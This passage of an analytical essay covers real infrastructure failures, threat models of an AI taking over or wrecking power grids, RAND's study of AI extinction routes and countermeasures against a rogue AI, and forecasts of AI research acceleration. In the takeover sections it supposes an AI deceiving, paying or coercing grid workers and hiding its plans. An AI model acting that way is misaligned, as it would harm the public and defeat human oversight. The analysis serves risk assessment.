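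Some of that speed came from relay settings rather than physics. Engineers had set some relays to react to trouble far beyond their own lines, as a backup in case other equipment failed. The Task Force estimated that without those settings, an overloaded line might have kept working for 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below it. As little as 15 extra minutes might have let people see the problem and cut off power to enough customers in Ohio to contain it.

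The Iberian grid collapsed because its voltage was too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts went offline in Badajoz, and then 928 megawatts across five provinces.

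Load shedding started automatically but could not stop the collapse, because it is designed to correct a shortage of power. Cutting off customers leaves lines with less load, which tends to raise their voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch them on manually and had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

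According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain's voltage had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30. In the half hour before the collapse, operators brought two bouts of power swings between Spain and the rest of Europe under control. Their countermeasures, including reducing the flow to France, raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range.

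### How operators restart a grid

A large power station needs electricity to start, because its pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators can bring it in from a neighbouring grid. Otherwise they need a black start, in which a station uses its own batteries or diesel generator to start without outside power. Hydroelectric plants are good at this because they need little power to open their gates and start a turbine.

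The station then energises a line and supplies a few customers, forming an electrical island. Operators add customers and generators in small steps, since too much of either can make the island collapse. Before they join two islands, they have to match the frequency and timing of the alternating currents.

Spain restored power by importing electricity from its neighbours and restarting its own plants. Power was flowing through a line from France by 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and through the link with Morocco by 13:04. Several hydroelectric plants began black starts, which need no outside power, in the first hour. Portugal had only two stations capable of a black start, and they succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. A line from Spain sped up the restoration from 18:36.

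Both countries therefore depended on grids that were still running. If an attacker had blacked out the whole continent, every country would have had to rely on black starts, which do not always work the first time. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that even doubling the connections with neighbouring countries would not have made recovery faster, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. He also said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack.

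### Failures that spread through software

The 2003 blackout stopped spreading partly because electrical disturbances weaken with distance and strong lines can absorb them. Distance gives no such protection against a software fault. CrowdStrike sent out its update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, and in those 78 minutes computers crashed in airports, hospitals and banks around the world. The company traced the fault to its own code, which tried to read a 21st piece of input when it had received only 20.

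Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, because many could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, often one machine at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Similarly, if utilities one day rely on copies of the same AI model, a single fault in it could affect all of them at once, leaving no working utility nearby to help the others restart.

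The flash crash came from trading programs reacting to one another. An investment fund's program set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, though none of the programs was designed to cause a crash. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, which was enough to break the spiral, and prices began to recover. Power grids have no equivalent of this pause, which a market can tolerate without much harm.

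### An attack by people who had prepared for the repair

The attack on Ukraine was the only deliberate one of the five failures. Intruders had been inside the networks of three electricity distribution companies for months. On 23 December 2015 they used the companies' own remote-control tools to open breakers at dozens of substations.

The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, damaged the software in devices that linked substations to the control rooms, interfered with backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies were still operating under constraints two months later.

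An intruder who works only through a network can do little to stop a crew at a substation, because the crew can disconnect the remote link before closing the breaker. The attackers in Ukraine did not destroy the heavy equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, often with waits of two years or more, so if an attack had ruined many of them, the outages could have continued long after the spares ran out.

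### Fast failure and slow repair

In Spain, restoring the transmission grid took about 2,000 times as long as losing it. Relays already act faster than control-room staff, so an AI would not need superintelligence to do the same. Once a cascade has begun, people have to rely on defences they set up beforehand.

Yet people reversed all five failures. They could still reach the equipment or stop the software, and they had working tools and parts. In four cases nobody was trying to stop them, and in Ukraine the attackers did not physically confront the repair crews. None of these cases tests whether people could recover a system from a much more capable opponent that kept undoing their repairs, so these recoveries are only moderately reassuring.

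### How far AI runs infrastructure today

Most of the decisions that a grid needs within seconds are already automated, mainly by relays and conventional controllers that follow fixed rules. AI is more often used to advise staff. In 2025 California's grid operator began a pilot of a generative AI tool that analyses reports of equipment outages for its staff. Water companies mostly use machine learning to find leaks, forecast demand and suggest when to run pumps.

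Some companies let AI control equipment directly. Google announced in 2018 that an AI was adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits enforced by a conventional control system, and that operators could take over at any time. Tesla's Autobidder software uses machine learning to decide when large grid batteries should charge and discharge. In telecommunications, software already adjusts antennas and reroutes traffic automatically. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0 (manually run) to level 5 (fully autonomous). China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025.

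These examples suggest that direct control is most common where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse. They are not a reliable measure of AI's role, because utilities rarely publish details of how their control rooms work.

Official guidance favours keeping it that way. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which says that systems such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for industrial equipment. It also recommends that people stay responsible for decisions, that staff keep the skills to work without the AI, and that operators send data out to an AI rather than give it permanent access to the control network. Utilities can ignore this advice, but the European Union's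 AI Act will set legal requirements. Once the relevant rules take effect, AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water must be designed so that people can override or stop it.

Manual switching was too slow in the Iberian blackout, which gives utilities a reason to automate more but does not show that they need AI. In March 2026, ENTSO-E's experts recommended that generators help control voltage automatically and that emergency defences respond to fast voltage changes. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the technology for its recommended solutions is already available.

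### Whether an AI could afford to wreck the grid

A common objection to the takeover argument is that an AI that destroyed infrastructure would disable itself, because it runs on electricity and chips, and people maintain both. The objection is strongest for electricity, because data centres' backup generators usually have no more than a few days' fuel on site.

Chips would last longer. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, during which roughly 200 faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work. That is about 8 faults per 100 processors a year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the failed processors, half would still be working after about eight years. Cooling systems and power supplies would probably fail well before then.

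An AI that depends on people has a strong reason not to black out a country on purpose, but it could still cause a blackout by misjudging how the grid would respond to a command, just as some agents in the 2026 hacking tests misjudged whether their targets were real.

One reply to the objection is that an AI could run the grid instead of breaking it, keeping its own data centres supplied and deciding who got the rest. Repair crews might keep working because their families needed the electricity too. But the AI would depend on thousands of people who could refuse to work or sabotage equipment, and it would have to deceive, pay or coerce them for as long as it needed them.

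An AI could also wait until robots could replace those people. RAND, a US research organisation, has warned that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". But the AI would also need those robots to do the work of a whole industrial economy, including running power stations, repairing power lines, building transformers and making more robots. They would also have to make advanced chips, which at present requires lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers.

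The AI might not need all of this at first. If it lost 8 per cent of its remaining processors each year and could manage with a tenth of the original number, it would have nearly 28 years to build an industry of its own, provided that the power and cooling kept working. Waiting would also be risky, because people could use the time to discover its plans or build a rival.

### RAND's study of human extinction

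The ability to survive without people is one of four abilities that RAND identified in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer describes their work on three scenarios as an analysis of what each threat could physically do, though The Sociable calls the scenarios simulations.

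In the nuclear scenario, an AI launches all of the world's warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. The team concluded that this would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because there are so many people living in so many places. The warheads could not irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

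The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide alone would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

To succeed, the AI would have to do four things: adopt extinction as an objective; gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants; persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough; and keep operating after society had collapsed. The team judged that an AI lacking any one of these abilities would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people value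 its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. Vermeer prefers safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

Killing everyone is much harder than knocking out a power grid or a water system, so the difficulty of causing extinction is little guide to the chance of losing essential services. The study also assumes an AI that wants people dead, whereas the road builders in the motorway analogy do not want to kill ants. It concludes that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, but this does not cover an AI that ruined the environment while building computers.

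Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could make people do the killing, for instance by ordering one group to attack another, and that the AI would have no need to hurry. This answers the point about isolated survivors fairly well, but it assumes that the AI has gained lasting control, which the history of infrastructure failures suggests would be difficult.

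### Emergency measures that would break infrastructure

If an AI spread around the world and people could not remove it, governments might have to damage their own systems to fight it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the strength of the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the grid did not. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

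A government could instead try to shut down the internet. It might order the largest network companies to stop announcing routes for data, or disable the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run those servers, nine of them in the United States. But copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. A successful shutdown would disrupt industrial controls, finance, traffic systems and public safety services, and deprive people of the network they needed to coordinate their response.

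The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program restricted enough for people to control might be too weak to defeat the AI, while a less restricted one might become a second rogue AI.

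Vermeer concludes that existing measures are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should prioritise prevention and plan together before any crisis. The study excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer expects these to work better when people know where the AI is, so the doubts about existing measures apply only to an AI that has already spread.

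### Resilience or a ban

Harkness argues in UnHerd that trying to ban superintelligence is futile and that governments should instead make infrastructure resilient to unforeseen problems. Harkness doubts that even a superintelligence could end all human life, and points to failures that have already happened, such as the substation fire that closed Heathrow Airport in 2025. Harkness concludes that a future superintelligence is the least of our worries if poor maintenance can shut one of the world's busiest airports.

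The official investigations support the call for resilience. Better voltage control, regular tests of black-start plants and crews who can operate equipment by hand would help after a storm or a software fault as well as after an AI attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* adds that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one that obeyed a hostile government or a company seeking power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to slowing AI down, though their main concern is rival states.

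However, Harkness does not show that a ban would be futile, and a government could pursue both policies. Poor maintenance also makes superintelligence more worrying, because neglected equipment is easier to attack. Engineers usually plan for failures that are not aimed at weak points. A standard test is whether a grid can survive the loss of any single major component, and Digital Substation reports that Spain's grid passed it on the morning of the blackout. An intelligent attacker could disable several chosen components at once.

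## Models and measurements of how fast AI improves

Much of the work that would make infrastructure harder to attack takes years, and whether there is time for it depends on how fast AI improves. Progress could continue at roughly its present pace, or there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating.

### From Good's explosion to Christiano's gradual takeoff

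In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

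This argument gives a reason to expect a series of better machines but no reason to expect them quickly. If each design took twice as long as the one before, progress would slow down without ever stopping. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but later the AI supplies most of it, in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant from then on, ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as ability rises, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

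Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive, partly because an AI that learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb whole libraries. But nobody has measured recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, so his ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is compatible with any speed of takeoff.

Christiano argued for a slower takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that before anyone built an AI that could do all AI research, many companies would probably have built, and be using, AI that did most of it slightly worse. The world would then be changing fast before the most powerful systems arrived. Supporters of a fast takeoff often pointed to the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work directly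 on making their systems useful.

Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows at about 3 per cent a year and takes over 20 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any economic change in history. It would also have large effects sooner than a fast takeoff, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy.

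### A model of the feedback

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth replaced recalcitrance with a quantity researchers can try to measure, called *r*. They consider improvements in software alone, with no increase in the number of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and *r* is the number of times it doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

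Now suppose that AI does all the research. To double efficiency once more, the AI researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort comes in twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

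With *r* = 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort, but twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes 1.35 times as long. With *r* = 1.2, it takes 1.78 times as much effort and 0.89 times as long. The last column below assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
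|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 10 months |

When *r* is below 1, the feedback weakens and progress slows. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and faster than exponential when it is higher. If nothing else changed, *r* = 2 would produce an infinite number of doublings in just over ten months. That cannot happen, because there must be some limit to how much a given chip can do, and *r* would fall as software approached it.

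How far the process goes before it slows matters as much as whether it starts. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden added a limit on how far it can go. They also allowed for diminishing returns to parallel labour, since a hundred researchers rarely achieve a hundred times as much as one. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one year, but probably not more than ten.

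### Estimates of *r*

Davidson and Houlden used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If *r* were 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. If it were 3.6, each would take about 40 per cent less time than the last.

The range is so wide because the data are poor. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relies heavily on estimates from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared past gains in several kinds of software with the research effort behind them. They estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, but neither figure is for modern language models. Researchers usually have to infer effort from rough substitutes, such as the number of people publishing in a field. In AI, the number of researchers and computing power have also grown together, so it is hard to tell which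 caused the progress.

A central estimate slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence for an explosion. The model is more useful for showing how much a small difference in this value changes the timing. In the table, raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 shortens the time from thirteen years to nineteen months.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. An AI company could run a million artificial researchers and still have too few chips for most of them to test their ideas at the same time.

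If the model is changed so that labour and computing power matter equally, multiplying the labour by four only doubles the pace of research. If the chips for experiments also stay the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, compared with 0.89 in the original model, so progress slows down. It accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

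Davidson and Eth reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute fell in proportion to every gain in efficiency, this bottleneck would disappear. The reply works for small experiments but not for those that researchers have to run at nearly the full scale of the newest models, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make these models larger.

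In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to try to determine whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. They found that it easily could in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all when they accounted for experiments near the scale of the newest models.

### The slowest task limits the whole

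If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly and left the rest untouched, the researcher would finish ten times as much and no more. More generally, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The usual reply is that people can also automate the remaining tasks, or spend the time they save on whatever is slowing them down. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

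Readers' comments on Kwa's post show why the inference is uncertain. If coding once took half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, instant coding could at most have doubled code output. An eightfold rise means either that the other work limits output less strictly or that much of the extra code has little value. One commenter reports that their team now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before, which fits the second explanation.

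### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for it. It says growth would have to keep accelerating over a huge range, even though research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

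This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it does not show that *r* is below 1. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about four doublings. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the same period, so *r* for chips was about 5. An explosion requires only that AI adds researchers faster than the work gets harder. However, the record for chips cannot show that software will do as well.

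Thorstad's other objections include the weak return on extra resources and physical limits. In chess, for example, programs needed exponential growth in computing power for steady gains in playing strength. But equal gains on a rating scale may have very unequal effects, since a small gain can let a system finish a job it used to fail at. The objection about physical limits is stronger, but it shows only that an intelligence explosion must end. An explosion that ended after a few years' worth of progress might fall short of the boldest predictions and still leave utilities too little time to adapt.

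### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against judging AI's pace by the speed of research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products through society. Organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took about 40 years after the first central power stations to reorganise around electric motors. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

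Their argument fits power grids, where AI still mostly advises staff. It is much less persuasive about the feedback itself, because an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers without waiting for a regulator or a customer. It also gives little reassurance about an AI that breaks into a control system, because such an AI does not need anyone to adopt it.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how fast AI improves comes from METR. Its researchers have people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

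METR originally estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and, on a new and harder set of tasks, up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the pace holds, it will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, even without an intelligence explosion.

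The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

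A greater difficulty is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such work by letting them try many times and rewarding success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two tests of judgement from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a grid in an emergency probably takes judgement as well as skill at checkable tasks, so a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't translate into one for power engineering.

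### Epoch's search for acceleration

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: this index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Fitting a curve to past data is easy, so Epoch AI fitted each one to only the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added another result and repeated the test.

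Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

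This looks more like the effect of one invention that raised the pace than of feedback that keeps raising it. Epoch AI could not rule out such feedback, because several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. It also published the study in April 2026, before the most relevant evidence from inside the laboratories appeared.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measurements of how much of its research work AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index ranges from work done without AI to work AI does without human involvement. In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of it entirely alone. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*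 (2026).

The site also says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records to make the index. One copy of Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and another rated Claude's part in them. Using a Claude model to rate the contribution of Claude models could bias the scores, but the rise since February is still hard to dismiss because a constant bias would not produce it.

AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for an effect on progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, as measured mainly by Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident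 that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations METR considered for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Outsiders cannot choose between them because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers.

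METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, this takes the square of that figure, or four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as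 much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but such reports deserve caution. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. In a May review, METR (2026) gave this as one reason an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence. In a wider survey by METR (2026) that month, participants typically said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

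The slowest-task formula gives another check on the estimate of ten. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led in August had taken no time, and the rest had gone at its old speed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, people would also have had to do the other 74 per cent more than seven times as fast. That is possible if AI helped with nearly all of that work, as Anthropic's index suggests, but it is a large speedup to expect from collaboration.

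Cotra's calculation supports both sides of the dispute over bottlenecks. If it is right, bottlenecks are already severe, because ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, but they have not stopped progress from accelerating.

### Telling an exponential from an explosion

The early part of an explosion looks much like a fast exponential. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only 11 per cent less time than the last, which is about as much as METR's estimate of the doubling time can change with the method of analysis. The doubling time would take six doublings to halve. METR's chart also can't be used to read off *r*, because it tracks doublings of the time horizon rather than of software efficiency.

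Repeated acceleration would be more telling than a single shift to a faster trend. Epoch AI found one change of pace around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and METR found another at Anthropic from about October 2025. Separate inventions could account for both, but that explanation would be much less likely if the pace of progress doubled again within a year, and then again in less time. If Anthropic's progress instead continues at its new pace, it will follow a steeper exponential.

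The cause of an acceleration also matters, because a company can speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, whereas feedback should make progress accelerate even if chips and staff grow no faster than before. METR's assessment comes closest to testing this, but Anthropic removed material that included METR's reasons for crediting AI. Direct figures for how much progress each unit of research effort produces would help most, since they would give an estimate of *r* for these systems.

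Another sign is how broadly models improve. Fast gains in coding and mathematics could come from training on answers that a computer can check. If models began to improve as quickly at designing evaluations or choosing research directions, it would be harder to argue that some task still done by humans will slow down all the others.

Some apparent acceleration comes from adding together quantities that grow at different steady rates. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns 10 and triples every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes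 from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its growth rate rises each year although each company's stays the same.

Capability indices have a different weakness. The distance between two scores comes from a statistical model and has no natural unit, so a trend that is a straight line on one index could be a curve on another that ranks the AI models in the same order.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

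Many people have made forecasts of AI progress that are precise enough to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several of them with what happened over the following 18 months.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
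| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

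Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were already higher than most.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, in 2054. An OpenAI model solved the one on the equations of fluid flow less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

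In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. METR's staff also underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, after a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable.

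Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been no large-scale effect. Revenue is far higher than in even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd nevertheless reports that events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is describing the acceleration of research and Todd a wider set of events.

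This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will soon slow. It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because forecasts can also be too low when growth is exponential but steady. The forecasts also covered tests and revenue more than judgement or physical work, where models have improved less.

### The current disagreement

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

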